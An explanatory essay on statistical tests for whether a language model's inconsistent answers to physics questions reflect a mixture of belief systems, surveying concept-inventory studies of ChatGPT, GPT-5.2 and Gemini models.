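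Wording works the same way, and here the law of total variance is useful in practice because the tester knows which wording produced each answer. Suppose three wordings of the puck question, each with 100 draws, give Newtonian shares of 48%, 58% and 68%. The variance between wordings is 0.007 out of a total of 0.244, or about 3%, and chance alone would produce some of that. Graham and colleagues ran a similar test on 20 factual questions, each asked in a neutral form and with two irrelevant additions, such as the offer of a tip or a threat. Wherever a model's answers varied noticeably, the spread within a single form of the question was several times larger than the extra spread between forms.

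## Testing for a mixture with sets of linked questions

Asking a model the same question many times in fresh contexts can't show whether its answers come from a mixture of disagreeing authors. Several answers in one context may show this, because under the author mixture they all follow the same author. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) makes the equivalent point about a model that predicts tosses of a biased coin. You can't tell how sure the model is about the bias from its prediction for one toss, but you can from the sequences it generates when each prediction is added to its context.

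The ball, the puck and the crate suit this purpose because either belief settles all three questions. The test has four steps:

1. Before asking anything, write down which answers count as Newtonian, which as impetus, and which as neither.
2. Ask each question many times, always in a fresh context and at temperature 1, and record the share of Newtonian answers.
3. Ask all three questions one after another in a single context, leaving the model's earlier answers in view. Repeat this many times and shuffle the order of the questions. Each such conversation is a run.
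4. Count how often each pattern of three answers occurs in the runs. Compare these frequencies with the ones that the shares from step 2 would produce if the three answers had nothing to do with each other.

### What each explanation predicts

In the worked example, the Newtonian author has weight 0.6, the impetus author has weight 0.4, and each gives the other's answer to a question 10% of the time. The Newtonian author gives three Newtonian answers with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and the impetus author does so with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. All three answers in a run are therefore Newtonian with probability 0.6 × 0.729 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.438, or 44%. By the same arithmetic, all three are impetus answers in 29% of runs, and the remaining 27% of runs are mixed.

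If noise decides each answer separately, all three answers are Newtonian in 0.58³ = 20% of runs and all three are impetus in 0.42³ = 7%. The other 73% are mixed. The author mixture predicts the same figures when each question is asked in a fresh context, since each answer then gets its own author. A mixture would therefore show up as a rise in full agreement, from 27% of triples in fresh contexts to 73% in a shared context.

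| Explanation | All Newtonian | All impetus | Mixed | Compared with fresh contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author mixture | 44% | 29% | 27% | Much more agreement |
| Independent noise | 20% | 7% | 73% | No change |
| Sentence-wise voting | 20% | 7% | 73% | No change |
| A single wrong account | 1% | 8% | 91% (73% in one pattern) | No change |
| No account of physics | 12.5% | 12.5% | 75% | No change |

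The voting row assumes a vote share of 58% on each question, so this test can't separate voting from noise. The single wrong account is Buridan's version of impetus, in which a puck that meets no resistance keeps going. Its slip rate is again 10%. In 73% of runs, it gives the impetus answer about the ball and the crate and the Newtonian answer about the puck. It can't produce a 58% share on every question, so the fresh answers alone would usually rule it out.

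The last row assumes a model that answers by coin toss. A model that goes by familiar phrases would have a different share for each question, and rewording the questions would change those shares. Multiple-choice versions can also help separate guessing from belief, because wrong answers cluster more when they come from a belief. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (Diener, Frick and Kriek, 2026) measures this in classes of students with the entropy of the wrong answers. If 42% of a class gets a question with four distractors wrong, the entropy is 1.37 bits when the wrong answers spread evenly and 0.53 when they all fall on one option. On the questions in a standard mechanics test with the most concentrated wrong answers, most students who erred had picked the option that matched a known misconception.

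Disconnected fragments are harder to place in the table. A model with one rule for thrown objects and another for pushed ones might, in the same run, give consistent answers to two questions about a thrown ball but not to one about a thrown ball and one about a pushed crate. Asking two questions about each kind of situation would show this.

In the worked example, 20 runs are enough to tell a mixture from noise. A tester who declares a mixture whenever all three answers agree in more than half of the runs would be wrong less than 3% of the time, whichever explanation is true. But if authors followed their own belief only 60% of the time, all three answers would agree in 28% of runs, against 25% for noise, and no practical number of runs would separate the two.

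### Scores on a longer test

Asking more questions per run makes the test far more sensitive. Suppose one belief decides the answers to all 30 questions on a test, and each run's score is its fraction of Newtonian answers. Under the author mixture, the variance of this score is 0.154 from differences between authors plus 0.09/30 from their slips, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.40. Under independent noise, the variance is 0.244/30 and the standard deviation is 0.09. The average score is 58% in both cases, but under the mixture almost every run scores close to 90% or close to 10%.

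The gain is greatest for muddled authors. If they follow their own belief only 60% of the time, the standard deviation on 30 questions is 0.13 under the mixture and 0.09 under noise, and a few dozen runs are enough to detect the difference. The Force Concept Inventory has 30 questions, but they don't all depend on the same belief, so a tester would need to select the ones that do or write more of them.

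The signs of a mixture disappear if the tester asks each question in a fresh context, which is otherwise a sensible way to keep one answer from influencing the next. Each of the 30 answers then gets its own author, so the standard deviation of the score is 0.09 under the mixture too.

Some scores built from linked questions lose the same information. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sample answers to a factual question and to several related ones. They multiply the share of right answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for the related ones. With the puck as the main question and the ball and the crate as the related ones, the score is 0.58 × √(0.58 × 0.58) = 0.34, whether the model switches between two belief systems or answers each question at random with the same odds. They designed the score to predict whether a right answer survives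 misleading context, and it does help with that. When other speakers pressed for a wrong answer or steered towards it, one model's accuracy fell by 16.0% on the questions that scored in the top 35%, and by 25.7% on those in the bottom 35%.

### Bao and Redish's model analysis

Physics teachers have had the same problem interpreting class scores. An average of 60% can come from a class in which 60% of students always use Newtonian reasoning and the rest never do, or from one in which every student uses it 60% of the time. *Model analysis* (Bao and Redish, 2006) describes a method for distinguishing the two.

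Researchers start with a group of questions that an expert would answer from a single idea, and sort each option into the Newtonian model, the common wrong model (a force always acts in the direction of motion), or neither. For each student, they build a matrix with one row and one column per model. The diagonal holds the share of the student's answers that came from each model. The cell in the Newtonian row and the wrong model's column holds the square root of the product of those two shares, so it is zero for a student who used only one of the two models. Averaging the matrices of all students gives the matrix for the class.

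| Entry in the class matrix | 60% pure Newtonians, 40% pure impetus believers | Everybody mixes the two beliefs 60 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Newtonian share (diagonal) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Impetus share (diagonal) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Newtonian and impetus together (off the diagonal) | 0 | √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49 |

If the matrix averaged the students' shares without first multiplying them, it would be the same for both classes.

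To apply the method to a language model, a tester treats each run as a student. Real runs lie between the two extremes, because authors slip and because a short run can come out all of one kind by luck. With the numbers of the worked example, the entry off the diagonal should average:

| Questions per run | Author mixture | Independent noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
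| 30 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

Bao and Redish's rule of thumb counts mixing as significant when this entry exceeds half the square root of the product of the two diagonal entries, which is about 0.245 here. On 30 questions, the entry for the author mixture exceeds that limit even though every author follows their own belief 90% of the time. A tester should therefore compare the entry with the value expected from independent answers rather than a fixed limit.

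The method requires knowing the models beforehand from interviews with students. It also assumes that people seldom misapply the model they are using, which Bao and Redish estimated happens around 10% of the time. They applied the method to five questions of the Force Concept Inventory, answered by 778 students in 14 classes at the University of Maryland. After traditional teaching, the diagonal entries were 0.46 for the Newtonian model and 0.50 for the wrong one, with 0.25 off the diagonal. They concluded that most of these students were inconsistent, and that a given student would probably use each model on about half of the questions.

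The average of 0.25 doesn't fit that description well. A student who splits five answers three to two contributes 0.49, and one who splits them four to one contributes 0.40, so only about half to two thirds of the students mixed the models at all. The rest gave all five answers from one model. Real people seem to include both consistent believers and muddled ones, so the single slip rate in the worked example is a simplification.

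Bao and Redish's scoring also shows how guessing can be mistaken for a belief. Of the 25 options in their five questions, 13 count as the wrong model, 7 as Newtonian and 5 as neither. A program that picked options at random would choose answers that fit the wrong model 52% of the time. The guessing would be detectable because the program would choose an option that fits neither model 20% of the time, compared with 3% to 5% for the students.

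The original method gave no margin of error. Smith (2016), in *Representing uncertainty on model analysis plots*, adds one by recalculating the result for all 64 combinations of shifting each matrix entry up or down by its standard error. For a class of 85 students, the calculated probability of using the correct model was 0.51, with a range from 0.44 to 0.59. Collecting more runs is easier with a language model. After 100 runs of three questions, the standard error of the off-diagonal entry is about 0.02, which is small compared with the gap between 0.13 and 0.34.

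### A model that sticks to its first answer

Answers within a run can also agree without a mixture of authors. An assistant that has just claimed that the puck slows down may stay with that claim because conversations in its training text tend to be consistent. For example, a model might give a Newtonian first answer 58% of the time, then on each later question keep to the side it took first with probability 0.63 and otherwise draw afresh at the same 58% rate. Its second answer would be Newtonian with probability 0.845 after a Newtonian first answer and 0.214 after an impetus one, the same as for the author mixture. Over three questions, 41% of its runs would be all Newtonian, 26% all impetus and 33% mixed. The author mixture gives 44%, 29% and 27%, and it would take several hundred runs to distinguish the two.

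Adding controls is more useful than adding runs. In the most informative control, the experimenter writes the first two answers into the model's side of the conversation, one Newtonian and one not, and the model answers only the third question. The table gives the probability that the third answer is Newtonian.

| Model | After Newtonian, then impetus | After impetus, then Newtonian |
|---|---|---|
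| Author mixture | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Sticks to its first answer | 0.845 | 0.214 |
| Copies its latest answer | 0.214 | 0.845 |

For the mixture, an answer of one kind cancels an answer of the other, whichever came first. A real model may fall somewhere in between, since later answers counted for less than earlier ones in Bigelow and colleagues' experiments on Llama.

The source of the answers also matters, because an answer that the text attributes to somebody else is much weaker evidence of who is writing. Under the author mixture, it should therefore shift the weights less. Many models defer to other speakers anyway. Xu, Zhao and colleagues took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. If a model moves just as far when "a friend" says that the puck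 slows down as when it has said so itself, its shifts reflect deference and provide little evidence about authors.

The linked questions should also look different from each other. In the wording used so far, the Newtonian answers about the puck and the crate both begin with "No", so a model that repeats its first "No" would seem to hold a belief. If the crate question instead asks whether the push equals the friction, the Newtonian answer is "Yes". When the wording differs enough, a model can stay consistent with its first answer only by working out what the same belief implies in a new situation. This ability is most of what the mixture explanation requires, even if the model infers nothing about authors.

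Some inconsistency is normal when the surface details of a question change, because people are inconsistent then too. Bao and Redish cite an experiment by Steinberg and Sabella, who asked engineering students to compare the forces on an object moving vertically at constant speed. When the object was a metal sphere on a platform moving smoothly down, 90% answered correctly. When it was a lift rising on a cable, 54% answered correctly, and 36% thought that the cable had to pull harder than gravity. A model that faithfully imitates people like these students will also give different answers about spheres and lifts.

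A last control is to include questions whose answers don't depend on either belief about motion, such as questions about chemistry or arithmetic. A model may answer carefully in some runs and carelessly in others, and this alone would make its physics answers right or wrong together. If chemistry scores rise and fall with motion scores across runs, the runs differ in something broader than a belief about force. The broader difference could still come from a mixture of reliable and unreliable authors, of the kind that Joshi and colleagues studied.

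### The average after the first answer

Under the author mixture, each answer changes the probability of the next one, but the average of the new probabilities, weighted by how often each answer occurs, stays at 0.58, as in the worked example. Statisticians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The model's own answer adds no information about the world, so it should not shift the probability on average.

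Falck and colleagues explain the property with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A model could predict the next result directly, or first invent data for the missing patients and then predict. The second prediction, averaged over many invented sets, should match the first. If it does not, the model has created information out of nothing, which they call an introspective hallucination.

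Falck and colleagues tested this on six models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, with artificial data. The models read 50 tosses of a biased coin and continued the sequence. Over 25 further tosses, most models except GPT-4 stayed within the range expected of Bayesian predictions. Over 100 tosses, the models left that range more often. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main comparison, and GPT-3.5 deviated under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short texts about symptoms and disease. The researchers conclude that learning from context is not Bayesian.

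That conclusion is weaker evidence against the author mixture than it sounds. Falck and colleagues point out that small errors add up over long sequences. With a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, a model goes wrong in 3% of runs of three answers and in 63% of runs of a hundred, and sets of linked physics questions are short. Coin tosses also have no authors, so a model's poor performance on them is little evidence of how well it distinguishes a physicist from someone who believes in impetus. The models Falck and colleagues tested are several generations old.

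Even short runs of questions don't guarantee Bayesian behavior, though. *Position* (2025) reports on a different kind of network, trained on artificial data to make Bayesian predictions. These networks became slightly too certain over the first few steps of their own output, then held steady. A three-question test uses those first few steps. The title of *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) states a middle position, that the models follow Bayes' rule on average but not in each case. If the order of the text causes the violations, averaging over many question orders should shrink them, which is another reason to shuffle the questions.

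So a tester should run the check on the model and questions at hand, asking the crate question first in some contexts and second in others. If the mixture holds, the share of Newtonian answers to it should be the same in both. But the puck question itself changes the context. Its mention of frictionless ice suggests a physics classroom before the model has answered anything, which could raise the share of Newtonian answers without violating the mixture. To avoid this, the tester can show both questions in both conditions and vary only which one the model answers first. With 400 runs in each condition, the check can detect a difference of about 7 percentage points.

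Failing this check refutes the simple mixture, in which fixed authors answer and each answer only updates their weights. Passing it is weak evidence for the mixture, because the model that sticks to its first answer also passes if every question has the same Newtonian share, such as 58%. The check is stricter when the questions have different shares. Suppose the Newtonian share is 70% for the puck question and 45% for the crate question when the model answers each one first. If the crate question comes after the puck question, the sticking model gives it a Newtonian answer 0.63 × 0.70 + 0.37 × 0.45 = 61% of the time, while under the mixture the share stays at 45%.

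### Whether any result could refute the explanation

Critics can object that a mixture of authors fits anything. This is true of answer frequencies if there are no limits on who the authors can be. Three questions with two possible answers each have eight answer patterns, so eight imaginary authors, each with one fixed pattern, can reproduce any set of frequencies, including the 20%, 7% and 73% of pure noise. Falck and colleagues cite a more general theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti, which shows that, under mild conditions, any sequence in which order makes no difference is equivalent to a mixture. Without limits on the authors, the only thing left to test is whether order matters.

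The mixture explanation is testable if its authors are specified in advance. The worked example has two authors, whose answers are fixed by theories that physics teachers described decades ago. Only the Newtonian weight and the slip rate remain to be estimated, and the answers about the ball and the puck are enough to estimate both. If 58% of the answers are Newtonian and the two answers agree in 82% of runs, the weight must be 0.6 and the slip rate 10%. The explanation then predicts that all three answers will agree in 73% of runs, which can be tested by asking the third question.

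Each adjustable number added to the explanation weakens the test. If both authors may have a separate slip rate for each question, the explanation has seven adjustable numbers. The eight pattern frequencies add up to 1, so only seven of them are free, which leaves almost nothing to test. Adding a fourth question fixes this, because it gives 15 free frequencies against nine adjustable numbers. The question could be about a spacecraft that switches off its engine far from any planet, which an impetus believer expects to slow down. Four questions also make it easier to distinguish the mixture from the sticking model. The mixture would give consistent answers to all four in 66% of runs, compared with 55% for the sticking model, and a couple of hundred runs can show that difference.

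With the authors named and enough questions, several outcomes would count against the explanation:

- The patterns in shared contexts match the fresh shares multiplied together, even on a long test. Answers in one context then have no author in common.
- Agreement disappears when the questions no longer share words or a yes-or-no format. The model was copying.
- The order of the supplied answers decides the next answer, or the Newtonian share shifts after the model's first answer, with the text of the questions held constant. The simple updating of weights is then wrong.
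- The wrong answers in the runs that are mostly wrong scatter over many distractors. Those runs have no impetus author behind them.
- A context that clearly points to a physics lecturer leaves the answers as mixed as before. This would refute the strong form of the explanation.

None of these would refute the weaker claim that the model contains the Newtonian account, because a model can learn Newton's laws and still answer each question separately.

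A defender of the mixture explanation can usually revise it to fit a failed test, but the revision should make its own prediction. If the author may change partway through a run, agreement should fall as the questions move further apart. A tester can check this by placing unrelated text between them. But a model that copies its latest answer shows the same decline, so the revised explanation loses much of its advantage over copying.

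The other way to repair the mixture account is to assume that the human authors are less consistent. A slip rate of 40% would explain why a model hardly ever agrees with itself, but that rate can be checked against people, whose consistency has been measured with concept inventories. If the rate that fits the model's runs is well above the rate in any human group that could have written the training text, inconsistent authors don't explain the excess.

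## Applying the tests to models' answers on physics questions

Researchers began giving physics inventories to chatbots early in 2023. In *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?*, Kortemeyer (2023) gave the January version of ChatGPT the Force Concept Inventory once, with the pictures described in words. ChatGPT got 18 of 30 questions right, the score the test's designers suggest as the threshold for Newtonian thinking.

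Kortemeyer connected several of the errors with impetus. ChatGPT answered more than once that an object moves off in the direction of a new force regardless of its earlier motion, and once that the object returns to its earlier motion when the force stops. The inventory also contains questions similar to those about the ball, the puck and the crate. ChatGPT answered that a steadily decreasing upward force acts on the rising ball, that the puck moves at constant speed on a frictionless surface, and that the push on a steadily moving box is greater than the resistance.

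Those are Buridan's answers to all three questions. But in the last question of the inventory, about the forces on a tennis ball in flight, ChatGPT correctly left out the force of the hit, which Buridan would have included. So no single theory of motion explains all four answers. A mixture of belief systems could explain them if the questions had separate contexts, and so could disconnected fragments. One run isn't enough to distinguish these two explanations.

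In *AI and the FCI*, West (2023) gave ChatGPT a lightly reworded version of the ball question in February of that year. This time ChatGPT gave the Newtonian answer and explained that nothing pushes the ball upwards once it has left the hand. The two tests used different versions of ChatGPT, so this is not a clean repeat, but pairs of answers like this make a mixture look attractive.

West's follow-up, *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4* (2023), is a better test because West regenerated the answers. About a third of GPT-3.5's answers varied noticeably over ten tries, and the rest changed at most once. A mixture can explain this variation, but it has trouble explaining the arguments that came with the answers. If each answer follows one author, a wrong answer should come with a sensible argument from a false premise. West instead judged the arguments for almost all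 of GPT-3.5's 15 wrong answers to be random or self-contradictory. In one question, a ball on a string is moving north when the string breaks. GPT-3.5 correctly wrote that the ball leaves along the tangent, then wrote that the tangent points east, and then chose a path that curves west.

West suspected that text about balls on strings often contains "tangential" but has no reason to contain "north" more than any other direction, which is an explanation based on familiar phrases. In West's earlier paper, the model's explanations were also thoroughly confused on the questions where its answers kept changing.

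GPT-4 got 28 of the 30 questions right, and its answers hardly ever changed, so there is almost nothing for a mixture of belief systems to explain. One of its two errors came from an ambiguous question about a pushed box. GPT-4 answered as if air resistance mattered, and gave the right answer when West added that it didn't.

GPT-4 did worse when West's questions didn't sound like a physics test. In one of three brief trials, West wrote as a parent whose toddler had been racing toy cars off a table, and asked if the big truck flew further because it was bulkier. GPT-4 agreed that the greater mass could be the reason, but the distance depends on how fast the truck leaves the table. An author mixture would produce something like this, because a parent's story should give more weight to authors who don't teach physics. But the parent had also suggested the wrong answer, and West grants that the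 question was harder than the inventory's version.

### Wrong answers that repeat

By 2025, researchers were testing models on many more questions, usually as screenshots. In *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o dozens of inventories in 35 languages and collected three independent answers to each question. Two wrong answers to the same question matched 66% of the time, compared with 25% if GPT-4o had picked at random from the usual four wrong options. When all three answers were wrong, they were identical in 53% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance.

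This result rules out blind guessing as the main source of the errors, but either a shared misconception or a repeated misreading of the picture would produce it.

Kortemeyer and colleagues point out that the training text probably differs from language to language, so under a mixture the weights of the belief systems should differ too. Yet questions that were hard in English stayed hard in translation. Where all three English answers were wrong, GPT-4o got the translated versions right only 18% of the time, compared with 82% where all three were right. This is weaker evidence against a mixture than it seems, because students in many countries share the same misconceptions and GPT-4o often answered in English anyway.

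Polverini and Gregorcic (2025), in *Multimodal large language models and physics visual tasks*, tested 15 models on 102 questions, nearly all of which depended on a picture. They asked each question only ten times, because earlier studies had found that models tend to answer a question correctly every time or pick the same wrong option every time. A mixture that gave substantial weight to both the correct answer and a wrong one would switch between them when asked repeatedly.

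### An inventory the models had not seen

All of these tests had circulated for years, so a model might have learned the answers. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) used a test that was not online when they collected their data. It has 21 questions on relative motion, such as how fast a drone moves as seen from a passing boat. The physics is textbook material, but the situations and the wrong answer choices are new.

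Between December 2025 and January 2026, Tufino and colleagues showed screenshots of the questions to three models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked each model each question 30 times, always in a fresh context and at temperature 0.7. The models had to describe the picture, work through the physics, and then choose an option. The researchers read all 1,890 responses, including the correct ones, and judged whether each one described the picture correctly, got the physics right, and chose an option that followed from its reasoning. They compared the results with those of 267 first-year physics students.

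Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89%, GPT-5.2 73% and the students 62%. All three models were right nearly every time on 11 of the 21 questions. Most of the errors were on a few of the other questions, and GPT-5.2 never answered the drone question correctly in 30 tries.

By the law of total variance, roughly two thirds of the variance in GPT-5.2's correctness lies between questions, and a third between repeated answers to the same question. Two new answers to the same question differ in correctness about 13% of the time, compared with 49% in the worked example. This doesn't refute a mixture, because the Newtonian weight may vary from question to question, but it means that one side has nearly all the weight on most questions.

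### Whose wrong answers they are

If the models' errors came from human misconceptions, the wrong options they choose most often should also be the ones students choose most often. The table lists the questions on which at least one model gave the same wrong option in more than a quarter of its runs. Each cell shows the most common wrong option and how often it occurred.

| Question | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Students |
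|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (drone seen from a boat) | C, 100% | C, 40% | C, 7% | B, 9% |
| 15 (liquid on a frictionless slope) | E, 93% | none | none | A, 30% |
| 16 (the same with friction) | A, 70% | D, 43% | D, 27% | C, 24% |
| 17 (pendulum in free fall) | B, 40% | none | none | A, 27% |
| 20 | B, 47% | B, 87% | B, 3% | A, 42% |
| 21 (orbital motion) | D, 57% | none | none | A, 10% |

In each of these rows, the model's most common wrong answer differs from the students'. Only 21% of the students answered question 15 correctly, so human misconceptions were common, but GPT-5.2's most common error was still different from theirs.

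The models' rare errors look more human. In ten cases across the whole test, a model's most common wrong option came up in fewer than a quarter of its runs, and in seven of these it was also the students' most common wrong option. On question 6, GPT-5.2 was wrong in four of 30 runs, each time choosing the option that 43% of the students chose. A small weight on authors who think like these students would produce this pattern. But the counts are tiny, and three of the seven matches are on one question, where most of the errors came from misreading pictures.

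Tufino and colleagues conclude that models converge on a single distractor while students spread out, because the entropy of the answers was significantly lower for each model than for the students. But that entropy includes the correct answers, so a model that is nearly always right has low entropy however its errors are distributed. Students' errors can also be concentrated. On question 20, 89% of students' wrong answers were the same option, compared with about half of GPT-5.2's. Which wrong options the models choose is better evidence against the models sharing human misconceptions than how concentrated those choices are.

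The study is a limited test of the author mixture. It includes no linked-question test because each question had its own context. Also, a prompt that asks for a step-by-step physics derivation probably favours authors who know physics.

### Errors from misread pictures

Most of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture. In the drone question, the drone flies straight across the river, at right angles to the boat, so it moves faster as seen from the boat than from the shore, whatever the two speeds are. GPT-5.2 described the drone as flying partly along the river. It reasoned correctly from that description that the answer depends on the speeds, and chose C, "impossible to determine". Someone who saw only that choice might conclude that GPT-5.2 didn't understand relative velocity.

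Misread pictures can also produce a spread of answers that looks like disagreement about physics. In *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals for Multiple Choice* (Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn, 2026), OpenAI models each answered a version of the question about the ball on a string 40 times, with the possible paths drawn in a figure. GPT-5-nano at a low reasoning setting split its answers 50%, 30%, 12.5%, 5% and 2.5% across the five options. In their written answers, the models all gave the tangent, in some form, as the ball's path, but they differed on which arrow in the figure showed it. The semantic entropy of the chosen options would therefore have been high even though the physics was Newtonian throughout.

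Models can also answer correctly while misdescribing the picture. On question 15, both Gemini models were right in all 30 runs, although Flash misdescribed the picture in 23 of them and Pro in 25. The mistake happened to concern one of the wrong options.

Anyone investigating inconsistent physics answers should therefore first ask the question in words alone, because if the inconsistency disappears without the picture, belief systems were not the cause. In the study by Kortemeyer and colleagues, GPT-4o got 81% of text-only questions right, 79% of those with an unnecessary picture, and 49% of those where the picture was needed.

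Newer models read some kinds of pictures much better. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 100% on a task with circuit diagrams, and that ChatGPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 both scored about 95% on Feynman diagrams, which physicists use to represent particle interactions. But the improvement is uneven. When Tufino and colleagues repeated their test with the successor to Gemini 3 Pro at temperature 1, accuracy rose from 13% to 100% on question 20 and fell from 40% to 17% on the drone question.

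### What more reasoning changes

Some models write out reasoning before they answer, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much. In the main test, Tufino and colleagues turned reasoning off for GPT-5.2, because OpenAI doesn't let users set the temperature when it is on. They then repeated the 30 runs at medium and high effort.

| Question | Main type of error | No reasoning | Medium | High |
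|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (pendulum) | Physics | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 21 (orbit) | Physics | 43% | 97% | 93% |
| 15 (liquid, no friction) | Picture | 7% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | Picture | 10% | 63% | 50% |
| 16 (liquid, friction) | Picture | 3% | 23% | 13% |
| 4 (drone) | Picture | 0% | 7% | 13% |
| All 21 | | 73% | 85% | 86% |

The pendulum question is the study's best candidate for a mixture. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 chose the correct answer in 18 of 30 runs and the same wrong answer in the other 12, and it described the picture correctly every time. In the correct runs, it explained that a rigid rod can keep the weight moving in a circle while everything falls. But the wrong runs don't match what an author with consistent beliefs would write, because the model argued that the weight moves in a straight line and then chose "parabolic motion" as the closest option. At medium reasoning effort,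 it never made this error.

With reasoning, the share of correct answers rose from 60% to 100% on the pendulum question and from 43% to 97% on the orbit question, which contradicts the author mixture's prediction. On that account, the reasoning is just more text by whichever author the model is already following. It should make each answer more coherent but leave the share of correct answers unchanged on average, for the same reason that the model's first answer shouldn't shift the average of its second.

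A defender of the mixture view could reply that the effort setting makes the model imitate a more careful kind of author from the first word. That is possible, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what else the setting changes. If the reply is right, cutting the reasoning short after a few sentences should preserve most of the gain. If the gain instead grows with the length of the reasoning, the reasoning itself is improving the answers.

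Dunlap and colleagues found an even larger effect with a basketball released on a ramp one metre high. Each of the three options for its speed at the bottom follows from a different assumption. A ball that slides without friction reaches 4.4 m/s, a solid ball that rolls reaches 3.7 m/s, and a hollow ball that rolls, the best description of a basketball, reaches 3.4 m/s. GPT-5 chose 3.4 m/s in 2.5% of runs at minimal reasoning effort, 92.5% at low effort and 100% at medium effort.

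The answers to this question come closest to a mixture of whole accounts. GPT-5-nano at medium effort chose the hollow ball 42.5% of the time, the solid ball 25% and the sliding ball 32.5%. Its explanations generally matched its choices. Answers of 4.4 m/s typically didn't mention rolling, and answers of 3.7 m/s generally didn't consider a hollow ball. Each answer was coherent, unlike GPT-3.5's confused arguments. But the three accounts are simplifications of different quality, and one physicist might use all of them on different occasions, so they are not rival belief systems the way Newton's laws and impetus are.

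### Answers after a rebuttal

Dunlap and colleagues studied what happens when a user objects to a model's answer. They inserted an invented answer into the conversation as if the model had given it, added a user's rebuttal in favour of another option, and asked the question again. They did this ten times for every ordered pair of options, with 17 combinations of model and reasoning effort.

The basketball results show that a model can contain an account it almost never gives unprompted. At minimal effort, GPT-5-mini chose the sliding ball in all 40 fresh runs. But it chose the hollow ball whenever that answer appeared in the conversation, whether in the invented answer or in the user's rebuttal. This supports the modest form of the explanation, though recognising a good answer is easier than producing one.

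On the string question, GPT-5-nano adopted the user's option every time, at every level of effort. Overall, the models gave more weight to the user's rebuttal than to the answer attributed to them, the reverse of what a simple author mixture predicts. Stronger models and higher effort generally reduced this deference. So for the smaller models in particular, a change of answer after an objection is weak evidence about belief systems, and a linked-question test should contain no opinions from the user.

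GPT-5 at minimal effort did the opposite. It mostly kept the answer attributed to it on the string question, but never did so systematically on the basketball question. The tendency to stick to a first answer, which can look like a mixture in the linked-question test, therefore varies between questions within one model, so a tester has to measure it on the questions used in that test. These results cover only two problems, and Dunlap and colleagues did not calculate their statistical significance.

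### The same information asked for in different ways

Wolfram and Schein (2025) found in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs* that GPT-4o made the same mistakes when the phrasing or language of a prompt changed. But its answers were often inconsistent across substantially different prompts that relied on the same underlying information. Wolfram and Schein suggest that GPT-4o's answers may not reflect a single model of the world.

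The second finding fits the mixture explanation if different kinds of prompt make the model draw on different authors. The first finding is harder to explain this way, because a change of language should change the likely authors at least as much. Disconnected fragments explain both findings more easily, because a rule tied to one kind of question would still apply when that question is translated, but not when a different kind of question is asked. In the crate example, the model would give the same answer to "Is the push greater than friction?" in English and Italian, but an inconsistent answer to "What is the net force on the crate?" Wolfram and Schein's summary doesn't discuss physics separately, so this prediction still has to be tested.

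Some inconsistency comes from errors that don't reflect any writer's beliefs, so disagreement among writers can't plausibly explain it. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested models on simple relations in one and two dimensions, such as which of two events came first. The causes it identified include a tendency to answer "before" more often than "after", and an error in which the model works out how B relates to A but reports this as how A relates to B. Models could easily make the second error on physics questions about directions and relative motion.

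### How post-training narrows the mixture

The models in these physics studies are all assistants, but the author mixture describes base models most directly, because it describes what a model learns from predicting text. Post-training changes the mixture considerably. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) summarizes the persona selection account of Marks and colleagues, in which the other personas remain in the model but the weight shifts towards the helpful assistant.

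Post-training can greatly narrow the range of answers a model gives. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) calculated the exact probabilities of 30 possible number choices for 15 pairs of base models and their post-trained versions. In one pair, the base model's most likely choice was 17, with a probability of 17.8%, while the post-trained model chose 15 with a probability of 99.3%. Two independent answers from that post-trained model would differ less than 2% of the time.

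Post-training changed the favourite number as well as concentrating the answers on it. If it had only sharpened the base model's distribution, as a low temperature does, the favourite would still have been 17. The paper concludes that post-training itself concentrates the answers, on a target that the base model's distribution doesn't predict. An assistant's steady answer about the crate is therefore poor evidence of what most authors in its training text believed. The target is less arbitrary for physics questions than for number choices, though, because physics questions have right answers and developers reward them.

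The narrowing also appears in prose. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) had base models and their post-trained versions write stories, and found that post-training substantially reduced the stories' semantic entropy. Among post-trained models, the larger ones were mostly less varied. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed a family of open models, Olmo 3, through each stage of post-training, and found that the loss of variety was in the model's weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network), not in its reasoning before answering. How much variety a training method removed depended on the training data.

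When an assistant gives two conflicting answers to the same question in fresh contexts, a mixture of authors is a less likely cause than it would be in a base model. It is still possible, because the persona directions in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* survived post-training. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models further on stories about human characters and found that the characters' traits could pass to the assistant, which suggests that the model's representations of the characters and the assistant overlap. A prompt written like a pub argument might therefore still make the assistant answer somewhat like people who argue that way.

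An assistant with a consistent persona can also give inconsistent answers to physics questions. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* defines a persona by what persists across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style, but requires only the values to be consistent. An assistant could therefore fit this definition even if its answers about pucks conflicted with its answers about crates.

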